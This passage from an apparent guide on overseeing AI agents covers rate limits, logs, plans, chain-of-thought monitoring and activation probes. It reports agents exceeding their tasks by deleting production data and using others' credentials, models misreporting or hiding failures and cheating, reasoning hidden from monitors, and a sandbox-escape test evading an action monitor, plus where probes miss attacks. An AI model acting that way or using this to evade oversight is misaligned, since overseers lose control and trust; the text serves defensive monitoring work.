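The market access rule applies to each broker separately, but exchanges also have circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening and decide whether they still want to sell.

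Critics object that a trading halt can hasten the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who see the index approaching the threshold may sell at once for fear that they won't be able to later, which pushes the index past the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in "Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility", a 1994 article in the *Journal of Finance*.

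China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. A new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that night. The second threshold was only two percentage points below the first, so anyone still holding shares when trading resumed had good reason to sell quickly. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, though, so the episode doesn't prove that the breaker caused the selling.

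The American breakers did better in March 2020, when the first threshold halted trading on four days and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold on those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But its members had helped run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without halts. Still, the two cases suggest that the danger depends heavily on the design, and that closely spaced thresholds are worse than widely spaced ones.

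The objection applies to AI agents only when several of them share a single allowance and can see how much is left, which gives each a reason to act before the others use it up. Giving each agent its own allowance within a group limit removes most of that incentive. An agent working alone has no such reason to hurry, though it may still try to finish a task before its allowance runs out.

### Speed limits for automated cars

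Regulators of automated driving have had to decide when to allow a system a higher speed limit. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, in force from January 2021 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021), allowed this only up to 60 km/h. An amended version raised the maximum to 130 km/h from January 2023.

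When the system cannot handle a situation, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a fallback stop. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this stop, except after a severe failure. The car should then brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, apart from very short jolts to get the driver's attention.

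At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, a car travels 167 metres in the ten seconds before the fallback stop begins. It then needs another 35 metres to halt. This braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the braking rate. The table compares these distances with those at 130 km/h, assuming that the car does not slow down while it waits for the driver.

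| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the ten seconds after the request | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | About 200 m | About 520 m |
| Distance ahead that the sensors must cover | 46 m | 150 m |

The speed slightly more than doubles, but the braking distance grows almost fivefold, because it depends on the square of the speed.

At both speeds, the total is far longer than the distance the sensors must cover, so the driver can't protect the car from an obstacle that suddenly appears. The regulation requires the car to brake for such an obstacle itself, as hard as necessary, and to keep driving while it waits for the driver. The ten seconds are for problems that leave more time. For example, a system that can't continue past a motorway exit must ask the driver to take over while it still has time to complete a fallback stop before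 the exit if the driver does nothing.

A manufacturer may set a car's top speed above 60 km/h only if the sensors can detect far enough ahead for that speed and the car can change lanes during a fallback stop, so that it doesn't have to stop in the middle of fast traffic. The maximum is 130 km/h, and the car must slow down when rain or fog reduces how far the sensors can detect, or when the road is slippery.

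Likewise, several months of good behaviour is a weak reason for a deployer to raise an agent's limit, because a rare fault may not have occurred yet. Better reasons are that people now notice faults sooner and that the agent can stop without leaving a mess. An agent may also keep acting after someone presses stop. If it has already queued 50 deletions and the stop button doesn't clear the queue, those 50 count in addition to *b* + *rT*.

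### The UN driving rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules cover roads from motorways to city streets, so a single maximum speed would make little sense. Their main standard is that the system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent human.

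Manufacturers have to show this with a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must also have a system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, which auditors will examine, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They must record driving data and report on how the vehicles perform after sale. According to minutes of a March 2026 meeting, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

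The rules are not yet in force everywhere. One version is for type approval, the system under which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. Countries have six months to object to this version, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. It will take effect in early 2027 at the soonest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The United States belongs to a separate agreement, in which each country decides how to bring the rules into its own law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

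A safety case can cover factors that a fixed limit leaves out, but it is much harder to check. An inspector can test in an afternoon whether a car exceeds 60 km/h, but judging whether it drives as well as a competent person takes a lot of data and some agreement on what competent driving is. Most deployers of office agents have neither, so a fixed limit based on a calculation is more practical for them.

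### Signs that a limit is failing

A speed limit does not help when a single action does all the damage. The PocketOS deletion took one request, so a token bucket would not have prevented it. Actions that target a pattern, a folder or a whole database instead of one named item are a warning sign. A deployer should work out the worst result of one call before limiting the number of calls.

**The limit counts the wrong thing.** Knight had a control that blocked some orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the market price. But the problem was the number of faulty orders, not their price, and the control did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had. If costs or complaints rise while the count stays well below its limit, the limit may be on the wrong quantity.

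**The agent can change its identity.** The log then shows more and more new names, each with usage just below its allowance. A tester can check for this by sending a request under an invented name. If the system accepts the request and grants a new allowance, the limit does not work.

**Alarms can go unread.** On the morning of the accident, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault, starting an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Alarms that have no named recipient, or that go unanswered for days, are likely to fail in the same way.

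A drill will show whether an alarm works. The deployer triggers the alarm without warning, at an inconvenient hour, and times how long it takes someone to stop the agent. That time is also the best available estimate of *T*. If the drill takes 40 minutes, a bucket that holds 20 permits and refills at 20 an hour allows 33 deletions before the agent stops. If nobody has responded to a drill at night by morning, the deployer should assume that the agent can run all night.

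## Giving reviewers plans, reasoning and logs they can read

Someone who responds to an alarm has to stop the agent and then find out what it did. They may have four kinds of text to work from: a log of its actions, a plan it wrote before starting, the reasoning it wrote along the way, and an explanation it gives when asked. These can look equally authoritative, but the model writes all of them except the log, which comes from a program outside the model.

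| Output | Origin | Evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Infrastructure writes an entry as each request passes through | What the agent requested and what reply it got | It omits the reason, and requests that take another route leave no entry |
| Plan | The model writes it before acting | What the model proposed, given what it had read by then | The agent meets an obstacle and does something else |
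| Written reasoning | The model writes it while working | Considerations that probably influenced the next step | It leaves out something that mattered |
| Explanation | The model writes it afterwards, usually in answer to a question | What the model produces when asked | It sounds right but does not match the cause |

### Action logs

When an agent sends a request through a gateway, the gateway can record the time, the agent's identity, the request and the reply. Because the model has no influence on the log's wording, the log is the best evidence of what happened, as long as the agent cannot edit it. Some agents also keep a progress file that may look like a log, but the model writes this file and can make mistakes in it.

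Even a genuine log has gaps. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion straight to Railway, so a gateway at PocketOS that relayed only calls to approved tools would not have recorded it. The cleanup agent at Anthropic used Malhotra's credentials, so a log that recorded only credentials would have listed the 200 deletions under Malhotra's name. A reply of "success" can also mislead, because from Railway it now means only that the 48-hour wait before a deletion has begun. A deployer should therefore log the agent's identity separately from the credential, and record the state of the system after each change as well as the reply.

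Logs can also be too long to check in full. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of an agent's 400 daily calls needs three hours and 20 minutes to read the log. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for unearned marks where they knew the AI was weak.

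For the agent that makes 400 calls, this suggests showing the 20 changes first and collapsing the 380 reads. Reads of files that contain a password or token also belong at the top, since such a read was the first visible sign of trouble at PocketOS.

### Plans

A plan lists the steps the model proposes. It is useful because it is short and the user can correct it before there is any work to undo. But it shows only what the model proposed with the information it had at that point, and an agent often learns something new after it starts.

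If GPT-5.6 Sol had written a plan to delete the three virtual machines its user named, the plan would have been accurate at the time. A reviewer who approved it would have had no reason to expect the model to delete three others.

A plan limits what the agent does only if a program outside the model enforces it. For example, if the approved plan names three machines to delete, the program could extract those names and reject a request to delete any other machine. This works only for steps that name a specific action and object, so a reviewer should send back a step like "tidy up the test environment" for more detail before approving it.

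### How developers use plans and logs

Developers who use coding agents often treat the plan as a reliable account of what the agent did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 such developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 12 (not all the same people) worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews covered what developers do before, during and after an agent's run.

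Before a run, the developers set limits and drafted plans with the agent, often breaking a task into small pieces. During the run they did very little. Most never went looking at the agent's reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Most of the oversight they described came afterwards, when they reviewed the finished code, and they had developed four shortcuts for that:

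- They checked the plan instead of the work, on the assumption that the agent had followed it. One developer said, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests, and in some cases the agent had written those too.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and explanations for anything odd.
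- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

Some developers also gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if the answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Others let agents run freely on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. But the first shortcut fails when the agent departs from the plan, which is when a review matters most.

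The study can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through, because it recorded what developers said about their work and ran no tests. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which makes skipping live monitoring more reasonable than it would be for an agent that runs all night. They were experienced programmers at well-resourced companies, so a less technical user would probably rely on the shortcuts more.

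A deployer can make the first shortcut safer by putting the plan and the log side by side. A program matches each planned step to the logged actions and highlights any action that matches no step. The reviewer can then start with the highlighted actions and still keep most of the shortcut's time savings.

### Explanations after the fact

A model asked "Why did you delete the volume?" generates new text from the question and whatever record of the session it has. It has no record of the internal computation that produced the deletion. Its answer may be correct, but a wrong one would read just as smoothly. News reports described the PocketOS agent as having confessed, but a person who confesses remembers what they did and why.

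Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about cheating in its tests, even those that acknowledged the actions often described them as allowed, possibly because of a genuine misunderstanding. So a reviewer who asks an agent whether it broke any rules may get a sincere-sounding "no" even when it plainly did. It is better to ask the agent what it did, check the answer against the log, and let a person decide whether the rules allowed it.

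Explanations are still useful in an investigation. If the agent's explanation for deleting the volume is a credential mismatch, an engineer knows which log entries to check first.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Experiments have found that explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes but can also make people accept more of them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made them rely on the model more, whether its answer was right or wrong.

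Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. They were right about 59 per cent of the time with no help and about 74 per cent of the time with an explanation from ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, they were right only about 35 per cent of the time, which was worse than with no help.

Reviewers' average accuracy improved because the explanations were usually right. But an approver's job is to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, and in those cases the explanations made reviewers' decisions worse. A deployer who measures only overall accuracy could therefore add explanations and record an improvement even though reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors.

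*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. For example, following a highlighted route through a large maze is much quicker than solving it from scratch. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check.

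This probably accounts for much of the disagreement. An explanation that a reviewer can easily check helps to reveal errors, whereas one that only argues for an answer makes that answer more persuasive. For example, a reviewer can check "No program has written to this volume since 3 March" in seconds, but "This volume is no longer needed" is only an argument.

Sources seem to work in the same way. In the experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A link helps a reviewer who opens it, so an approval screen should show the relevant line of the source alongside the link.

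### How far to rely on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation, because the model writes it before acting and each new word depends on the words before it. If an agent writes that it will use an access token it found in another project's file, a monitor can stop it before it does so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

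The method works only if the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task and does not adjust what it writes to suit a reader. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile. Research from late 2026 suggests that both conditions are weakening.

AISI tested the first condition with maths problems that models had to solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed six-minute problems at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent study, used a wider set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

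An agent can make many decisions, such as whether to delete a volume, that would take a person less than 40 minutes of thought. A model like Astra may not need to write anything down to make them. These times are only a rough guide, because decisions about storage differ from maths problems.

For the second condition, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use. Still, in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they anticipated.

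OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model. It still expects the changes that make models more intelligent to make their written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

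Developers can also damage written reasoning by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) also affected the model's reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

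Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This compares two runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

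Anthropic has made the same type of mistake as Google. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's reasoning texts to the program that scored the model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't prove that the models learned to leave things out of their reasoning, but it weakens the case for assuming that a model isn't doing something because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

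Monitoring only actions would not solve the problem. AISI instructed models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the model's refusals, which occurred in 64 per cent of all runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

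For a deployer, written reasoning is much better at raising suspicion than at removing it. If the reasoning includes a plan to use someone else's password, the reviewer has good reason to stop the agent. If it contains nothing unusual, the reviewer has learned little, and a risky action should face the same checks as before. The lack of a warning means even less when the reasoning is the main clue. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports this weakness from recent research. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, are one attempt to address it.

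Deployers who train or fine-tune a model should not score its reasoning during training. Those who buy a model can't control this, but at every upgrade they can check the developer's safety report to see whether the model's reasoning was scored and whether the model has become harder to monitor. OpenAI, for example, states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. A firm should therefore retest a monitor that worked well on the older model before relying on it with the newer one.

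### An approval screen for deleting a volume

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a login error in a company's staging system. The agent decides to delete a storage volume, and a program outside the model holds the request until a person approves it. The approval screen could look like this:

| Line on the screen | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Delete volume 7f3a | The held request |
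| Environment | Production | Cloud provider |
| In use by | Customer booking service | Cloud provider |
| Last write | 4 seconds ago | Cloud provider |
| Newest separate backup | 91 days old | Backup service |
| Can anyone undo this? | No | Cloud provider |
| Credential | Token created for managing web domains | Access system |
| User's task | "Fix the login error in staging" | Session record |
| Agent's reason | "This is an unused staging volume." | Agent |
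| Expected effect | "No customers will be affected." | Agent |

The first eight lines come from infrastructure, and the last two come from the agent. A reviewer who saw only the agent's lines would have good reason to approve. The other lines show that the volume is in production, that a customer service wrote to it seconds ago, and that the company would lose three months of data.

The agent's lines should go at the bottom, under a label such as "The agent's statement, not checked". Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The screen could even hide the agent's reason until the reviewer has read the facts. A program can also compare the two parts and warn the reviewer that "staging" in the agent's reason contradicts "production" in the provider's record.

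The program must take the volume's identifier from the held request and use it to look up everything else. If it used a name from the agent's message instead, and the agent had confused two volumes, the reviewer would see accurate facts about the wrong one. After approval, the program should send exactly the request the reviewer saw. If the agent changes the identifier, it needs a new approval.

Many reviewers would prefer a plain sentence, such as "This will permanently delete the live booking database," to a table. A fixed template filled with the provider's data can produce that sentence safely. If a language model writes the sentence, it is another model output and belongs with the agent's lines.

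Facts from infrastructure can also be wrong or misleading. Somebody has to label a volume "production", and a forgotten volume labeled "staging" may hold live data. The time of the last write is harder to get wrong, but an archive untouched for a year may still be the only copy of the firm's tax records. If the backup service doesn't respond, the screen should show "unknown" rather than a blank, which a hurried reviewer may take to mean there is no problem.

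To test the screen, the deployer can submit a request to delete a dummy volume with a false reason, then resubmit it with a different false reason. Only the agent's two lines and any warning based on them should change. If any other line changes, the agent's text is affecting a part of the screen that the reviewer treats as fact.

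## Reading a model's internal activity with probes

Even when a model writes nothing about a decision, the decision comes from numbers that the model computes. A probe reads those numbers directly, so it can raise an alarm when the written reasoning looks harmless.

Most published probes are designed to detect people misusing a model, mainly for cyberattacks, rather than agents making mistakes on their own. The method is the same for both, but error rates measured on misuse may not apply to agents' mistakes.

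### Activations and linear probes

Language models process text in pieces, each a short word or part of a longer one. Engineers call these pieces tokens, a third meaning of that word. A model has a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece. In Beam, a model made by Reflection AI, the layer that the company's probe reads produces 5,120 activations per piece.

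A single activation usually means little, but certain combinations tend to be higher when the text is about breaking into a computer than when it is about repairing one. A linear probe detects such a combination with a weighted sum:

*s* = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) ÷ *n* + *c*

Here *x*₁ is the list of activations for the first piece of text, *x*₂ the list for the second, and so on for all *n* pieces. The list *w* holds one weight for each activation, and *w*·*x* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe averages these sums over the text and adds a constant, *c*, to get *s*. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns *s* into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the program flags the text.

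Suppose a model had only three activations for each piece, and the probe's weights were 0.5, −1 and 2. A piece with activations of 2, 1 and 0.5 gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If the next two pieces give 3 and −1, the average is 1. Adding a constant of −3 makes *s* equal to −2 and the score about 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the text through.

### From labelled examples to a response

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe, which detects cyberattacks by users of Beam. The company started with about 52,000 conversations, some from real use and others from an automated attacker that tried to provoke harmful behaviour. A language model divided the conversations into segments and labelled more than a million of these harmful or harmless. It left a segment unlabelled if its judgements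 conflicted.

Some of the harmless examples need to resemble attacks, or the probe may learn to flag any mention of security. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used questions such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax data breach.

To train the probe, engineers run the examples through the model without changing it and record its activations. A program then adjusts the probe's weights until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low.

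A probe trained on labels for whole conversations can learn to score harmless text as partly harmful. Two conversations may open with the same innocent question, and only one may turn harmful later. The shared opening then has both labels, so ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by giving more weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score is highest. Reflection AI labels each segment of a conversation instead. In its comparisons, probes trained on segment labels were much better at locating harm, but slightly worse at telling whether a conversation contained any.

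Developers have to choose the threshold using a separate set of examples, because a probe does better on the examples it was trained on. Reflection AI chose a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of the harmless sessions in that set. Google gave each kind of error a penalty and chose the threshold that minimised the total. The penalty for a false alarm on an ordinary prompt was ten times that for a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wanted almost never to obstruct ordinary users. A firm whose agent can delete customer records might set the penalties quite differently.

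Finally, the deployer decides what happens when the score crosses the threshold. The program can refuse the request, pause the agent, alert a person or pass the case to a second monitor. If the agent can do something irreversible, the program has to hold each tool call until its score arrives. Even then, the alert may come too late to stop the first harmful step. In Reflection AI's test, the first alert came after the first harmful segment in 28 per cent of the harmful sessions, and there was no alert in another 6 per cent.

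### What a probe costs

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed to produce its answer. A second language model has to process the same text itself, which can double the cost of running the system if that model is as capable as the first.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each piece of text. They estimate that passing the same piece through the 4-billion-parameter version takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

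Besides the arithmetic, a probe can take up extra hardware and delay replies. Reflection AI ran Beam on four processors for 64 simultaneous users and held back each piece of a reply until the probe had scored it. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, Beam's total output fell by only 0.6 per cent, but output per processor fell by about 20 per cent. When the probe shared one of the original four, total output fell by 4.8 per cent, and the typical wait for the first piece of a reply rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A firm with a fixed number of processors would probably do better to have the probe share one.

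Probing also requires access to the model's activations. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines has this access, and Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its probe to two widely used programs for running such models. A firm that pays to use a developer's model over the internet normally receives only text. It can ask which probes the developer runs, or pass the text through a small open model of its own and probe that model.

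### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes meant to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A plain linear probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks. When the researchers placed attacks in prompts of around 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary program code, the same probe missed 99 per cent.

The probe fails because it averages over the whole prompt. Suppose a harmful request of 100 pieces averages 3 on the weighted sum, and the other 899,900 pieces average −1. The average for the whole prompt is then −0.9996, almost the same as it would be without the harmful request.

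One fix is to use only the highest-scoring pieces. One probe of this type caught all the long attacks but flagged 44 per cent of long harmless prompts. A prompt with 900,000 pieces has 900,000 chances to produce a misleadingly high score.

The researchers selected a compromise that worked better, a probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive pieces and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single odd piece without letting the rest of a long prompt average out a short attack. The probe missed 3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at similar solutions.

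Google also trained a probe directly on long prompts. It did slightly better on them, but training cost 22 times as much.

The table compares the plain probe and the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to look for attacks in the text.

| Input | Error | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | Flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
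| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts | Flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several messages | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The selected probe roughly matched Flash overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed about twice as many of the attacks that developed over several messages, which is a serious weakness in monitoring agents because agent sessions are long exchanges.

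### Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model

Google's researchers then combined the two in a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute handles the clear cases and one that uses more handles the rest. The cascade has two thresholds. If they were set at 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the system would accept any prompt that scored below 0.1, flag any that scored above 0.9, and send those in between to the larger model.

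A cascade that sent 8 per cent of prompts to Flash made fewer errors, by Google's weighted measure, than the probe or Flash alone. Google also reports that a cascade beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That cascade presumably sent fewer prompts to Flash, since sending 8 per cent of them, if they were of average length, would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone. The margins of error are wide, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

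Adding a weaker monitor to a stronger one can improve on the stronger one alone, probably because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A deployer who can run two monitors should therefore prefer two that work differently.

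Google has since put misuse probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses, drawing on this research.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI's probe, Iris, has a running memory, so its score for each segment of text also reflects what came earlier in the session. The company compared Iris with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read each segment together with the text before it. With thresholds that flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in the validation data, Iris caught 93.1 per cent of harmful segments in the test data and Kimi K3 caught 72.7 per cent.

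The gap almost closes when the unit is a whole session:

| | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless segments flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught, stricter threshold | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, stricter threshold | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Harmful sessions in the test averaged about nine harmful segments, so a monitor could miss several and still catch the session. If an alert ends the session, Iris has only a small advantage at the 5 per cent setting. Its advantage is larger if the deployer wants to block only the harmful steps or can tolerate very few false alarms.

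Iris also flagged more segments labelled harmless than Kimi K3 did. Many of these were in sessions that also contained harmful segments. Iris flagged 21 per cent of the segments labelled harmless in those sessions, compared with 0.8 per cent in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of the flagged segments, many looked harmful, which suggests that some of the labels were wrong.

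The comparison favours Iris in one respect, because Reflection AI trained it for this task on a million labelled segments, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions and one attempt at each segment. A language model trained for the task might have done better, but it would still have cost far more to run than Iris.

### A million sessions

Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, so that a million sessions include 100 harmful ones. A probe with a 93 per cent catch rate and a 5 per cent false alarm rate catches 93 of them. It also falsely flags about 50,000 of the other 999,900 sessions, so only about one alert in 540 is genuine.

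A person who spent two minutes on each alert would need about 1,670 hours to review them all, or nearly 42 working weeks of 40 hours. Few reviewers would stay attentive with 539 false alerts for each real one.

The deployer could raise the threshold. At the rates Iris achieved at its stricter setting, the probe would catch 80 of the 100 harmful sessions and produce about 9,800 false alerts. Review would take about 330 hours, and 13 more harmful sessions would get through than at the lower threshold.

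It works better to add a second stage, in which a language model reads every session the probe flags. If the model confirms 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would pass 84 harmful sessions and about 500 harmless ones to a person, who could review them in under 20 hours.

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions caught, of 100 | False alerts | Hours of review |
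|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93 | 50,000 | 1,670 |
| Probe with a stricter threshold | 80 | 9,800 | 330 |
| Probe and second stage | 84 | 500 | 19 |

The second stage can't recover the seven sessions the probe missed, and it misses nine more. It will also confirm far more than 1 per cent of the probe's false alerts if both monitors mistake the same security questions for attacks.

The 5 per cent figure may be too high, because Reflection AI measured it on harmless sessions that it had chosen to be difficult. At the same threshold, Iris raised an alarm in only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless sessions from real programmers. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 5,600 false alerts, which would take about 190 hours to review without a second stage. A deployer therefore needs to measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic before hiring reviewers or buying a second model.

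### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic has tested a second stage on real traffic. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) in conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier, built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the request and the answer together. The final score combines the two, with slightly more weight on the probe.

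In a shadow deployment in December 2025, the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system marked 0.05 per cent for refusal, which was fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe had flagged. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have blocked about one exchange in 18, rather than one in 2,000.

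The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as an earlier one that used a separate classifier on every exchange. Some of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software, not from the probe. The probe made the system about an eighth as expensive to run as a similar two-stage system without one.

### Sparse autoencoders

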